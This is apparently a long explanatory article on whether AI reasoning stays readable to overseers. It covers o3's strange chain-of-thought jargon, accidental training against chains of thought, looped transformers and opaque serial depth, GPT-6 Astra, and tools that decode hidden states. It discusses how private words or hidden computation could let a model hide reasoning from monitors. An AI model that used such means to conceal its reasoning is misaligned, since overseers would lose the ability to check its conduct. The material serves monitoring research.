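| Natural drift | A replacement for ordinary words, no better or worse | Penalising them costs nothing |
| Conflicting habits | The result of two learned routines interfering | They appear mostly on unusual questions |

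o3 used the word "marinade" slightly more often on ordinary science questions than on tests of its alignment, which is evidence against the idea that it used the word to hide its reasoning.

The idea of leftovers is based on how reinforcement learning rewards a successful attempt as a whole, including tokens that didn't contribute to the success. Suppose a model makes sixteen attempts at a problem, eight succeed, and the scaled rewards are +1 and −1. A useless word appears in four attempts. On average, two of the four will be right and two wrong, so the rewards cancel out. But in about 28% of such groups, at least three of the four will be right by chance, and the update will make the word more likely. In another 28%, at least three will be wrong, and the update will make it less likely. The word's frequency therefore drifts by chance, with no consistent direction.

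Training consistently reinforces a word only if the word is correlated with success. If the model tends to write "vantage" just after a good step, the word will appear more often in correct attempts, and most updates will make it more likely, even if the answer would have been the same without it. 1a3orn compares this to an athlete who wins in red socks and keeps wearing them.

The way the repeated strings look fits this account. Nostalgebraist gave o3 eight of the odd words and asked it to think about them until it had worked out what they meant. o3 tried counting letters and substituting synonyms. Then it repeated the odd words itself fourteen times and went back to the puzzle, shifting letters along the alphabet, without noting any connection between the puzzle and its own repetition. Another user added some of the words to an ordinary request, and o3 ignored them. When the user added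 random words instead, o3 commented on them and they affected its output.

These informal tests suggest that the words mean little to o3 when it reads them in a prompt. Schoen objects that the tests are no evidence of how the words affect o3 when they appear in a thought. During training, prompts and thoughts appeared in separate, marked channels, so o3 may have learned to treat the same word differently in each. The code book argument depended on the same possibility.

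Repetition could also help without meaning anything. 1a3orn quotes a thought in which o3 repeats a few words more than ten times, writes "Ok I'm going insane" and "Let's step back", and then returns to the question. A long run of empty words may push an unsuccessful line of reasoning further back in the text, where it has less influence. In a comment on the same post, Jose suggests that the odd words may give the model extra passes through the network to compute, as filler tokens do. This is a weaker version of the leftovers hypothesis, since Jose would expect performance to drop slightly without the words.

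Schoen thinks that repeated strings of these words are almost certainly useless, but that some single uses of the same words certainly do something. Nostalgebraist agrees that some uses look more purposeful than the long loops, but sees only a slight distinction between the two, because o3 often switches from one to the other within a thought.

### Safety training made the repetition worse

Schoen at first attributed the repetition entirely to capabilities training, but revised that view after seeing earlier checkpoints. Before safety training, o3 already used "Redwood" and "Myself" often, but strings like "disclaim disclaim illusions" were far rarer than in the released model. *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* also describes such repetition as relatively infrequent before alignment training.

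OpenAI's safety training for o3 included deliberative alignment, which fine-tunes a model on written reasoning about safety rules. The training therefore acted directly on the wording of o3's thoughts, which apparently became less legible. This surprised Schoen, who had understood from OpenAI that its safety training had little effect on legibility. The comparison doesn't show which part of the safety training was responsible, or that such training must have this effect.

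Readers of o3's thoughts had usually discussed the repeated strings together with the new uses of "scoreboard" and "aggregator". The finding shows that the new uses were already there before safety training, while the repeated strings became common mainly after it. The strings are therefore poor evidence about what outcome-only training does.

DeepSeek fine-tuned R1 on readable examples before reinforcement learning, and R1's thoughts became easier to read. OpenAI fine-tuned o3 on written reasoning after reinforcement learning, and o3's thoughts seem to have become harder to read. So knowing that a company trained its model's thoughts directly isn't enough to predict how readable they will be.

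### Is drift the default?

Schoen argues that models trained on outcomes will drift away from ordinary usage unless something counters it. The main evidence is the comparison between o3's checkpoints, because it follows one model through one stage of training and doesn't depend on guesses about other companies. R1-Zero, from a different company, offers some support because its text was untidy and mixed languages. Schoen also quotes Meta's report on its coding model CWM, which found that gibberish usually lowered the reward and became rarer at first, but could increase later when some attempts containing it succeeded, especially on long programming tasks.

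The thoughts from before safety training reminded Schoen of personal notes typed on a phone, in a shorthand that has changed over the years until nobody else can read it. Schoen doesn't predict an alien language. Even when a reader knows the vocabulary, the reasoning can jump around so much that it fits several incompatible explanations for what the model did.

Nostalgebraist and 1a3orn reply that o3 is an outlier. Nostalgebraist has read thoughts from many model families, including Gemini, Grok, Qwen, GLM and Kimi, and found nothing nearly as strange. Some of these models are more capable than o3, and some probably had more reinforcement learning. If solving harder problems required strange language, they should use it too. On one chemistry question, R1 wrote sentences such as "Perhaps I misread the name", while o3 wrote "Simpler: Use bridging illusions." R1-Zero is evidence against Schoen's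 view as well as for it, because DeepSeek rewarded only its answers and format, yet nostalgebraist remembers its thoughts as much more legible than o3's.

According to nostalgebraist, how legible a model's thoughts become depends on details of its training and on how it wrote at the start, and current training pushes only weakly toward or away from legibility. 1a3orn puts more weight on the text a model is trained on just before reinforcement learning. 1a3orn is unimpressed by the new jargon, arguing that bored nine-year-olds could invent as much in five minutes, and regards o3's strangeness as a flaw that a better method would remove.

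Schoen answers that a few words with private meanings can be enough to mislead an overseer, if they are the words for what the overseer most wants to know about, and that the argument was never about inventing a language. Schoen seems to be right that a few words can be enough, and the "Redwood" example shows how it could happen. But jargon is easier to deal with than a new language, because a glossary can explain the words once somebody has found them.

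1a3orn also suspected that OpenAI had published only the strangest thoughts, perhaps one in a thousand. The word counts rule this out for the repeated words, which 1a3orn accepted are common. But the only full transcripts readers can see are still the ones OpenAI selects.

### What other companies did

Comparisons between companies' models would be more informative if outsiders knew how each company trained them. Schoen suspects that the models with readable thoughts had some training on those thoughts, deliberate or not. Nostalgebraist objects that this makes the theory very hard to test, because strange thoughts count as evidence for it and clear thoughts are taken to mean that the company must have intervened.

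Some interventions are now public. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* reports that Anthropic accidentally let the programs scoring Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 see the models' thoughts in 8% of training episodes. OpenAI made a similar mistake with GPT-5.4 Thinking, where the affected scoring program handled 1.5% of attempts. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* adds that Claude Opus 4's thoughts were also exposed, apparently because Anthropic's priorities about avoiding this were unclear.

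A scoring program with access to a model's thoughts may not use them in its scores. OpenAI looked for an effect of this access on its own models' scores and on how well observers could monitor the models, and found none. Redwood Research considers this moderately strong evidence against a large effect, but points out that a bias too small to measure could add up over a very large amount of training. These tests did not measure whether words kept their ordinary meanings.

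The review also describes two ways a company can shape a model's thoughts without scoring them. Training the model to give clear and polite answers can make its thoughts clearer and more polite too, since the same network produces both. A company may also fine-tune a new model on the output of an older one, which passes on the older model's habits, good or bad.

Nostalgebraist and Schoen disagree about what Anthropic's models show. According to nostalgebraist, Anthropic has said that it stopped directly training its models' thoughts before Claude 4.5, although later models first learned from the thoughts of earlier ones. The later models' thoughts stayed legible, which nostalgebraist takes as a sign that starting with readable thoughts is enough to keep them readable. Schoen replies that the earlier thoughts already carried the effects of direct training, and that later thoughts were still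 accidentally exposed to it.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a countermeasure. If fine-tuning on readable thoughts counts, Schoen can accept that later Claude models stayed legible and still hold that drift is the default. If that fine-tuning is just an ordinary starting point, the same models support nostalgebraist's view. Developers need to know how long thoughts stay readable after such fine-tuning if later training doesn't reward readability. DeepSeek's small test of its language reward suggests that readability may not last, but the test measured only which languages the model used, not whether its words kept their meanings.

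### An experiment that could separate the views

Researchers could make two versions of one pretrained model, fine-tuning only one of them on readable thoughts. They would then train both with the same long reinforcement learning on outcomes, with no length penalty and no scoring program that judges style. A second pair would get the same training plus a reward for readability. Researchers should repeat each training run with several random seeds, since the seed alone could decide the outcome in Clark and colleagues' experiment.

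At each checkpoint, people would read passages about the same set of topics and say what the key words refer to. Keeping the topics fixed avoids the ambiguity in the "scoreboard" counts. If Schoen is right, readers should make more and more mistakes in most runs without the readability reward, including those that started from readable thoughts. If nostalgebraist is right, the runs that started from readable thoughts should mostly stay readable, and the others should vary. A model that scored no better with its new vocabulary than with ordinary words would be drifting rather than finding a better notation.

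The researchers could test what individual words do by editing thoughts halfway through and letting the model continue. They might replace "scoreboard" with "grader", with an unrelated word, or with the same number of filler tokens. If "grader" works as well as the original and the unrelated word does not, "scoreboard" has a meaning that people can learn. If every replacement works equally well, the word is probably a leftover or filler. Deleting it without a replacement would help to tell which.

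If the model performs well only with the original word, that word may have a private meaning, or the edit may have confused a model used to its own vocabulary. Jose raises the second problem about removing any words. The researchers could reduce it by briefly fine-tuning the model on edited thoughts before testing it again. If performance recovered, the model would have needed time to adjust rather than the private word.

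### Later OpenAI models

Published excerpts from GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a version for programming, still contain words such as "marinade" and "illusions". 1a3orn suspects that OpenAI trained these models partly on o3's thoughts. If so, they inherited the vocabulary and aren't independent evidence that training produces it. Two published thoughts from GPT-5.2 contain none of the well-known words, although one reader found their style still resembled o3's. Schoen describes the thoughts of some newer GPT-5-series models as much more polished, and for that reason suspects that OpenAI trained the models to write that way.

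OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex* system card reports that Apollo found 0.55% of the model's reasoning tokens were in a non-Latin script, compared with 0.016% for GPT-5 and 0.012% for a version of GPT-5.2. The share was about 34 times that of GPT-5. The foreign words often made sense as substitutes for English ones, like the Chinese for "at least" in DeepSeek-V3.2's reasoning. They were more common when the reasoning had deteriorated into loops.

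This measure is easy to repeat for each new model, but it misses foreign words in Latin script, such as Spanish ones, and every English word with a new meaning. A model could score 0% and still call its grader a "scoreboard". OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports no evidence that the newer model conceals reasoning inside ordinary text, but words can change meaning without the model concealing anything. The checkpoint comparison that Schoen and Nitishinskaya made for o3 would test for such changes more directly, and OpenAI could repeat it for each new model using the copies it saves during training.

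## Looped transformers: thoughts that are never written down

A patient reader can compile a glossary of o3's private vocabulary because o3 writes the words down. A looped transformer, a design also called recurrent depth, passes its hidden states through the same layers several times before it emits a token. It can therefore do more of its reasoning without writing it down, and the intermediate results exist only as lists of numbers.

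### Counting the layers

Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small open model from July 2026, has 22 layers and uses them twice for every token, as Raschka explains in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*. The hidden state that leaves layer 22 goes back into layer 1, and the model outputs a token only after the second pass. Each token goes through 44 layers, but the model stores weights for only 22. Ouro-Thinking, from ByteDance, has 48 layers and uses them four times, so each token goes through 192.

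Looping saves memory but not computation, since a second pass through 22 layers takes about as much computation as a pass through 22 new ones. Filler tokens give a model more hidden states to work on in parallel, while looping lengthens the chain of steps that can depend on one another. Suppose a model tracking the ball under the cups needed one layer for each swap. With 22 layers, it could follow 22 swaps before it had to write down where the ball was, and a second pass would let it follow 44.

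Raschka describes experiments in which extra loops barely changed how much a model memorised but improved its accuracy on maths problems with several steps.

### Huginn: loops trained on the next token

*Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, 2025) introduced Huginn, a much more heavily looped model with 3.5 billion parameters but only eight layers. The first two layers turn the text into hidden states, the next four form the loop, and the last two turn the result into probabilities for the next token. A token passes through 8 layers if the loop runs once and 132 if it runs 32 times. The loop starts from a random hidden state. On every pass, it receives its latest hidden state and the output of the first two layers, so the text stays available throughout.

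The researchers trained Huginn with the ordinary next-token loss on about 800 billion tokens of public text, including a lot of code and mathematics. They gave it no examples of hidden reasoning and no reward for correct answers. The number of loops varied at random from one training step to the next, averaging 32.

Unlike Quiet-STaR's thoughts, Huginn's hidden states did not start out in English, because the network began with random weights. Training adjusted the states through many small changes to those weights, and the model didn't have to choose a word until the loops were over. But the number of loops varied randomly during training, which may have made some of the states readable anyway. Almost any loop could be the last, so the model sometimes had to predict the next word from the state at the end of that loop. This pushes the state towards a best guess at the next word, though not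 towards showing how the model arrived at the guess.

Two earlier training runs failed. In one, the model learned to compute the same hidden state for every token. In the other, it did not use the state from the previous loop, and predicted just as well with one loop as with 32. Quiet-STaR similarly did not use its thoughts when it had no mixing head. Changing how the network rescales its hidden states and lowering the learning rate solved the problem.

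To measure what the loops contributed, Geiping and colleagues trained a matching model that went through the four middle layers only once. Its training stopped at 180 billion tokens, so they compared it with an early version of Huginn.

| Test | Twin without loops, 180 billion tokens | Huginn, 32 loops, 180 billion tokens | Huginn, 1 loop, 800 billion tokens | Huginn, 32 loops, 800 billion tokens |
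|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ, science questions | 73.2% | 80.6% | 47.1% | 93.5% |
| HellaSwag, choosing how a passage continues | 37.3% | 48.8% | 29.3% | 65.2% |
| ARC-Challenge, school science | 27.0% | 29.2% | 24.1% | 38.2% |
| GSM8K, with written steps | 1.8% | 9.0% | 0.0% | 34.8% |

Comparing one loop with 32 in the finished model exaggerates the benefit of looping, because Huginn was rarely trained with a single loop. The twin is a fairer comparison, but it used far less computation per token. A standard model with 132 different layers would have shown whether looping does anything that ordinary depth does not.

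Some tasks need more loops than others. Accuracy on HellaSwag is close to its peak after eight loops. On ARC-Challenge, eight to twelve loops are enough when the prompt contains only the question, but accuracy keeps rising up to about 32 loops when the prompt also contains 25 to 50 solved examples. The model seems to use the extra loops to take in the examples.

### Shapes in the hidden states

Geiping and colleagues followed the hidden states of individual tokens from loop to loop. Each state is a list of 5,280 numbers, so they plotted only the six directions in which the states varied most. They also measured how far each state was from the one the model reached after 128 loops.

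The states for most tokens soon settle on a fixed point. But in a GSM8K question that begins "Claire makes a 3 egg omelette", the state for "3" moves in an orbit. In another prompt, the state for the word "wrong" drifts steadily in one direction. Geiping and colleagues call this a slider and suggest it might help the model count its loops. Three identical dots in the same sentence behave in three different ways. The paths look similar when the loop starts from different random numbers, so they aren't just noise.

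The model also uses more loops on some subjects. When the researchers let it stop as soon as two successive loops gave nearly the same prediction, it needed about 3.5 more loops on average for questions about moral scenarios than for high school mathematics.

These measurements show where the model does more work, but not what that work is. Networks trained on arithmetic sometimes represent numbers with repeating patterns, so the orbit at "3" may well be part of a calculation. But the plot would fit either counting eggs or preparing the layout of the answer. To find out, an experimenter could push the state off its orbit and check whether the model then miscounts the eggs.

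### Reading a hidden state as a word

The logit lens, which showed the atomic numbers behind rows of dots, translates hidden states more directly. Nostalgebraist described it in 2020. To choose a token, a transformer compares its last hidden state with a stored list of numbers for each token in its vocabulary. A closer match gives the token a higher score. The lens makes the same comparison using a hidden state from an earlier layer.

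Suppose an invented model has hidden states of only two numbers and a vocabulary of three tokens, stored as (1, 0) for "6", (0, 1) for "7" and (−1, 0) for "the". If the hidden state is (2, 1), multiplying its numbers by the matching numbers for each token and adding the results gives scores of 2, 1 and −2. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities of about 72%, 27% and 1%, so the lens shows mainly "6". If the model is working out 2 × 3 + 1 and the lens shows mainly "7" for a later state, it looks as though the model multiplied first and then added.

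The logit lens always produces a list of tokens, even when the middle of the network represents things so differently from the end that the list means nothing. In *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025) therefore tried both the ordinary logit lens and a version called the coda lens on Huginn. The coda lens first passes the hidden state through Huginn's two final layers, which the model uses to turn the result of its loops into words.

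They gave Huginn problems with three one-digit numbers, such as (9 + 8) × 2, told it to answer immediately, and let it loop 16 times. It got 19% right. The lenses' output depended heavily on where in the loop the hidden state came from, as these examples of the top five tokens show.

| Hidden state after | Logit lens | Coda lens |
|---|---|---|
| First layer of the loop | 5, 3, 1, answer, None | answer, answers, tru, clarification, spa |
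| Fourth layer of the loop | inc, unity, friendships, igne, impulse | 6, 5, 1, 7, 2 |

A hidden state that looks unreadable with one tool may be readable with another. The state after the fourth layer looks like gibberish through the logit lens, but the coda lens reveals numbers in it. Lu and colleagues suggest that this layer is different because its output feeds both the next loop and the final layers. That fits the way Geiping and colleagues trained the model, since the final layers were trained to read this state after many different loop counts.

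Lu and colleagues then looked for step-by-step reasoning. They chose 67 problems that Huginn had answered correctly and in which the intermediate result and the answer were different single digits. For 2 × 3 + 1, a model that worked step by step should rank "6" higher in the early loops and "7" higher later. Instead, both digits rose quickly in the rankings during the first few loops, with the answer generally ahead. Around the sixth loop, the order briefly reversed in most examples. This might mean that the model was checking the answer against the intermediate result, but the researchers left that question open.

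This is weak evidence against hidden steps. The loop contains four layers, so Huginn could multiply in one layer and add in the next, and an observer who looked once per loop would miss the intermediate step. The rise of "6" is also hard to interpret, because Lu and colleagues compared it with the word "the", and any digit should rise above "the" when the next token is obviously a number. A digit unrelated to the problem would have been a better comparison.

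Their results on harder problems are more informative. Without written steps, Huginn solved 3.1% of GSM8K problems with four loops, 4.9% with 32 and 4.6% with 256. When it could write out its steps, it solved 24.9%, or 38.1% under a more lenient way of finding the answer in its text. If Huginn could carry a long solution from loop to loop, extra loops should have helped much more. But it wasn't specifically trained to do this, and a model trained on answers might learn to use its loops differently. Lu and colleagues also caution that hidden reasoning may be too subtle or too spread out for either lens to detect.

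### Coconut: hidden thoughts in place of written steps

Coconut, a method that Hao and colleagues published in December 2024, trains an ordinary pretrained transformer on written solutions, gradually replacing the written steps with hidden thoughts. To produce a hidden thought, the model feeds its last hidden state back into its first layer instead of choosing a word.

Huginn's loops for a token all happen at that token's position, whereas each of Coconut's thoughts takes up a new position in the sequence, as a written token would (*Thinking Deeper, Not Longer*, 2026). Coconut can look back at its earlier thoughts, but it has to keep them all in memory. In one comparison with a 24-layer network, storing 64 such thoughts took two to three times as much memory as the whole looped part of a looped model.

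Researchers can compare a hidden thought with the written step it replaced. If the step was "2 × 3 = 6", they can check whether the logit lens finds a "6" in the thought. But the thought doesn't have to contain what the step contained, as long as it helps the model predict the rest of the text. Coconut's training also adjusts the hidden thoughts directly, by working backwards through them from later errors. Redwood Research worries that this could produce changes that don't correspond to anything a person would understand. Reinforcement learning on written thoughts is less able to make such changes, because it mostly chooses among texts that the model already tends to write.

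### How far a model can go without writing

Hao's method and Geiping's both let a model reason for longer between words. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) proposes a measure for comparing such designs that doesn't depend on how engineers define a layer. The measure, opaque serial depth, is the length of the longest chain of basic operations that doesn't pass through anything a person can read.

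A basic operation takes at most two numbers. Adding four numbers therefore has a depth of 2, because the computer can add both pairs at the same time and then add the two totals. Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate the measure with a network that has one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. In the first hidden layer, each unit multiplies the input by a weight and replaces a negative result with zero, for a depth of 2. In the second, each unit multiplies its four inputs by weights, adds the products and replaces a negative result with zero, for a depth of 1 + 2 + 1 = 4. The output only multiplies and adds, for a depth of 1 + 2 = 3, which brings the network's total depth to 9.

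For a model that reasons in text, the count restarts at every token, so the depth is that of a single pass through the network. On the longest text the models can handle, this depth is at most 4,490 for the smallest of Google's Gemma 3 models and at most 11,662 for the largest.

The result depends on what counts as readable. Redwood Research counts a model's tokens as readable if the model first learned to produce them by imitating human material, if training added no new symbols or hidden states to what it can output, and if nobody has retrained it to use the tokens as a code for something else. Ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't change a token's status, even if the text becomes impossible to follow. By this rule, o3's "illusions marinade" is readable, while the lettered tokens that Ramji and colleagues taught their models are not. Redwood Research accepts that some "readable" text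 will be unintelligible so that a company can calculate the depth before it trains a model. The depth therefore indicates how much reasoning a model could do without writing, and a low depth doesn't guarantee that the writing makes sense.

For a standard transformer, Redwood Research gives the approximation

depth ≈ L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17),

where L is the number of layers, d is how many numbers a hidden state contains, S is the number of tokens in the text, and both logarithms are rounded up. A model with 60 layers, hidden states of 4,096 numbers and a text of 131,072 tokens has a depth of about 60 × (48 + 17 + 17) = 4,920. Looping multiplies this by the number of passes, and Coconut multiplies it by the number of hidden thoughts.

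| Design | Layers between readable tokens | Approximate depth |
|---|---|---|
| 60 layers, used once | 60 | 4,920 |
| 60 layers, looped twice | 120 | 9,840 |
| 120 different layers | 120 | 9,840 |
| Huginn, 32 loops, text of 4,096 tokens | 132 | 10,692 |
| 60 layers, 1,000 Coconut thoughts | 60,000 | 4,920,000 |

Redwood Research puts every open model that reasons in text below 17,000. Huginn falls within that range with 32 loops, despite its unusual design, but would exceed it with 64, at about 21,000.

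Sharing storage between loops to save memory would change this calculation. A transformer stores information about earlier tokens separately for each layer and, in a looped model, normally for each loop as well. Geiping and colleagues tried giving Huginn fewer storage places than loops. With 16 places, loop 17 overwrites what loop 1 stored, so the next token's first loop reads a result from loop 17 of the previous token. With 32 loops per token, each new token then adds about 16 loops to the hidden chain. After 100 tokens, the chain could be 1,600 loops long, whatever the tokens were. Korbak and colleagues' argument that long reasoning must pass through the text would no longer hold. Using only four storage places did not hurt Huginn's scores in a test of conversation. According to Raschka, Nanbeige's developers also tried sharing storage, but it made their model worse.

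*How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google model whose depth depends almost entirely on whether people can read what it passes along. DiffusionGemma drafts a whole stretch of text and revises it over several rounds, passing hidden states along with the draft from one round to the next. Its depth is at most 608,016 if what passes between rounds counts as unreadable, or 28.6 times that of the corresponding ordinary Gemma model, but the figure drops to 23,571, or 1.1 times, if it counts as readable. Redwood Research reports that Engels and colleagues argue they can often work out what these hidden states encode, but expects such methods to work less well as models grow.

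### What is known about GPT-6 Astra

On 1 September 2026, two days before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a new technique had improved the model's performance but would make less of its thinking visible. The technique was recurrent depth, and the report relied on an anonymous source with knowledge of Astra's development (Hashim, 2026, *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*). "Neuralese" is a nickname for reasoning in hidden states that people can't read.

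OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the depth of computation in the company's current frontier models, including Astra, "is within a factor of two of GPT-4". He added that monitoring chains of thought was getting harder, but for reasons that didn't depend on changes in architecture. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model …*, reports that OpenAI researchers said they had limited the use of looping to keep the model's reasoning legible, and that Pachocki promised more details later.

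In his statement, Pachocki neither confirmed nor denied that Astra loops. Raschka thinks it very likely does, but points out that a model with twice as many ordinary layers would fit the statement equally well. If Astra does loop, the public doesn't know how many times, whether OpenAI could raise the number after training, or whether the model can use the results of earlier tokens' late loops when it processes later tokens. OpenAI also hasn't explained whether its figure for depth covers one token or a whole answer.

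If Astra is twice as deep as GPT-4, it could be more than twice as deep as more recent models, which may have fewer layers than GPT-4. As an invented example, if GPT-4 had 120 layers, the models just before Astra had 80, and Astra's tokens pass through 240, then Astra would be twice as deep as GPT-4 and three times as deep as the models just before it. Redwood Research considers a twofold or threefold increase possible for this reason.

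OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra is harder to monitor than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Redwood Research finds the public evidence consistent with greater depth being a significant cause. Raschka attributes the change to shorter thoughts, which more capable models tend to write anyway. Checking either explanation requires knowing the architecture.

### Would the model have written it down?

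A looped transformer still emits a token after each set of loops, and those tokens can form an ordinary chain of thought, so Kahn is mistaken in writing that such a model puts only its final answer into natural language. Huginn did far better on GSM8K when it wrote a chain of thought. We don't yet know whether a model that can do more between tokens leaves out steps it would otherwise have written.

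Greenblatt wrote that the news about Astra, if true, might be the worst development for AI safety so far. Among other things, Greenblatt worries that a company could release a model that runs only a few loops and later increase the number with little or no extra training. An ordinary transformer can't be extended this way, because adding layers means training a larger and slower model. Other researchers told Kahn that they worried less about Astra itself than about competitors copying the technique and taking it further.

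Even a twofold increase in depth might matter. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* cites an estimate that multiplying a model's layers by 1.3 doubles the length of the tasks it can do without writing any steps. Doubling the layers would then double that length about 2.6 times, making it roughly six times as long. This is close to the gap between Astra's 40 minutes and earlier models' 6 minutes on the British institute's maths problems. But the estimate comes from open models that also differed in other ways, and reusing the same layers probably helps less than adding new ones. Raschka also thinks that most of Astra's improvement comes from better data and training methods.

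Researchers have not agreed on a limit above which depth becomes worrying. The researcher Fabien Roger has proposed that a model still relies mainly on text if no hidden chain exceeds 100,000 serial operations. By Roger's count, one pass through GPT-3 takes about 400, so the limit would allow 250 loops. Experts on circuit depth told another researcher, Geoffrey Irving, that a limit of this kind is useful only if it is very low.

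Several people argue instead that what matters is depth, and that looping is just one way to get it. A model with 32 layers looped twice has the same number of steps between tokens as a model with 64 layers used once. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* guesses that the looped model may even be slightly easier to monitor, because repeating the same weights limits what the network can compute. It may also be easier because the state at the end of each loop has to suit the same first layer, so a tool that can read it after one loop has a good chance of reading it after the next. The coda lens worked this way on Huginn, at least for finding numbers.

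The extra computation that loops require may also hold companies back. Nanbeige's developers found that a third pass brought only small gains and made training slower and less stable. In published research, loop counts have fallen as models have grown, from an average of 32 in Huginn to four in Ouro and two in Loopie, which has 20 billion parameters. Nobody outside the large companies knows whether the same holds for models of Astra's size.

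Shorter written thoughts don't show that a model is doing more of its reasoning internally. Raschka notes that the small GPT-5.6 Luna uses 80% more tokens than GPT-5.6 Sol to perform about as well, yet nobody considers Sol much less transparent for that reason. A better model may write less because it makes fewer mistakes that need correcting. But Sol may also skip steps that Luna has to write down, and token counts can't distinguish between these explanations.

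The closest thing to a direct test used a related design, the full-bandwidth transformer, which passes each token's last hidden state to the next token along with the word itself. Raschka reports that in a billion-parameter model, this shortened the written solutions to maths problems without lowering accuracy. The effect disappeared after the researchers trained the model to follow instructions. They did not check whether a larger standard model would also have written less, or which steps the shorter solutions left out.

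Huginn would allow a cleaner experiment, because the same weights can run with 8, 16, 32 or 64 loops. Researchers could train a copy on maths problems with a reward for correct answers, varying the number of loops as before, and then have it solve the same new problems at each setting. If loops replace written reasoning, the model should write down fewer of the necessary intermediate results as the loops increase, even on problems it solves at every setting. If extra loops only remove false starts and corrections, the model should still write down all of those results. Where some are missing, the researchers would know which numbers to look for in the hidden states, using the coda lens or a trained decoder.

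## Trained translators: turning hidden states into sentences

The lenses that researchers tried on Huginn turn a hidden state into a list of single tokens. Such a list can include the number 17 but can't express a plan such as "add the two prices, then halve the total". Researchers now train language models to translate hidden states into whole sentences, but it is hard to check whether the translations are true.

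### A message made of numbers

Andreas, Dragan and Klein worked on an early version of the problem in *Translating Neuralese* (2017). In one of their games, two cars that can't see each other have to cross an intersection without colliding. At every step, the network driving each car sends the other network a list of numbers, and training rewards only success in the game. The messages might give exact positions, or only indicate when a car enters and leaves the intersection. Andreas and colleagues called this language "neuralese".

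Nobody knows both neuralese and English, so there are no translated examples to learn from. Andreas and colleagues instead used records of people playing the same games. They treated a neuralese message and an English one as having the same meaning if both led a listener to the same beliefs about the speaker's situation.

Let z be a message and b what the listener can see. The listener's belief, β(z, b), assigns a probability to each situation the speaker might be in. By Bayes' rule, that probability is proportional to how likely the situation was beforehand, multiplied by how often a speaker in that situation sends z. The score of a possible translation z′ is

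q(z, z′) = average of KL(β(z, b) ‖ β(z′, b)),

taken over the situations in which the two messages occur. The score is zero if the beliefs are always identical, and the best translation is the human phrase with the lowest score.

Suppose the other car is equally likely to be approaching the intersection, in it or past it. Its network sends a certain list of numbers 8% of the time when the car is approaching, 64% when it is in the intersection and 8% when it is past it. A listener who receives the list should then assign the three positions probabilities of 10%, 80% and 10%. These figures are invented and cover a single view of the road.

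| Message | Approaching | In the intersection | Past it | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The list of numbers | 10% | 80% | 10% | |
| "Crossing now" | 10% | 70% | 20% | 0.0375 |
| "On my way" | 70% | 20% | 10% | 0.9144 |

"Crossing now" is the better translation. Andreas and colleagues also proved, for simple games with rewards between 0 and 1, that a listener acting on a translation with a score of D loses at most √(2D) in average reward. Here the limit is √0.075, or about 0.27.

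Andreas and colleagues chose translations that give the listener an accurate belief, because they wanted people to understand the networks as well as cooperate with them. They could instead have chosen the phrase that makes the listener act correctly, but that phrase may be false. In their example, one language names every shape and another has only the words "few" and "many", for the number of sides. The listener must pull a lever marked "large" or "small" according to the size of the shape. "Many" is closest in meaning to "hexagon", but "few" happens to make the listener pull the right lever.

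The method needs a list of the situations the speaker could be in and human messages from the same situations. Researchers can get these for a driving game, but not for a hidden state halfway through a proof. Current methods instead train a language model, often a copy of the one under study, to describe the hidden state in words.

### Asking questions about a hidden state

In 2024, Pan and colleagues introduced LatentQA, which trains a model to answer questions about hidden states. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), each training example consists of hidden states, a question and an answer. The researchers instruct the target model to, for example, talk like a pirate, and record its hidden states. They insert those states into a second model, which learns to answer questions such as "What is the assistant's tone?" A commercial model writes the instructions,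 questions and answers.

This training directly supervises the wording of the answers, so they stay readable. But it works only for questions whose answers the researchers already know. *Doc2LoRA Provides Decodable Representations of Scientific Ideas* (2026) also reports a failed attempt to reproduce LatentQA from the released code and model.

In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) expanded this training to about a million examples. "Activation" is another word for a hidden state. Their oracles also learned to answer yes-or-no questions about a text and to predict up to 20 tokens before or after the place a state came from. Any web page can supply examples for the prediction task. The researchers trained oracles for Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 2 9B, Qwen3 8B and Claude Haiku 3.5.

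One test used copies of Gemma fine-tuned to hint at a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of reading hidden states. It had never trained on states from a fine-tuned model, so its training had generalized beyond the models it learned from. Karvonen and colleagues warn that an oracle often answers even when its confidence is low, because its training didn't teach it to express uncertainty.

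*Current activation oracles are hard to use* describes a test on the written thoughts of Qwen3 32B. When the model writes "Wait" and changes course, the text so far often doesn't reveal why. The researchers asked an oracle for the reason at about 2,300 such points. About 10% of its answers were specific and correct. Only about 5% remained after the researchers excluded those that a language model could work out from the preceding text alone. On a broader set of questions about Qwen's reasoning, 49% of its answers were vague or generic.

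The oracle did better when the researchers pushed Qwen's hidden states slightly towards the concept of a pirate. It detected the change while the text still read almost exactly as before.

*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) recommends improving the training conversations and using hidden states from several layers. It predicts that the largest gains will come from a better training task that needs no known answers.

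### Describing a state so that another network can rebuild it

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduced such a task. A natural language autoencoder consists of two networks that start as copies of the target model. The verbalizer reads one hidden state and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor reads only the description and tries to reproduce the original list of numbers. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* explains that researchers can't check a description directly because they don't know what the state encodes, but they can measure how closely the rebuilt state matches the original.

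Leaving out a small adjustment, the verbalizer's reward is

r = −‖h − ĥ‖²,

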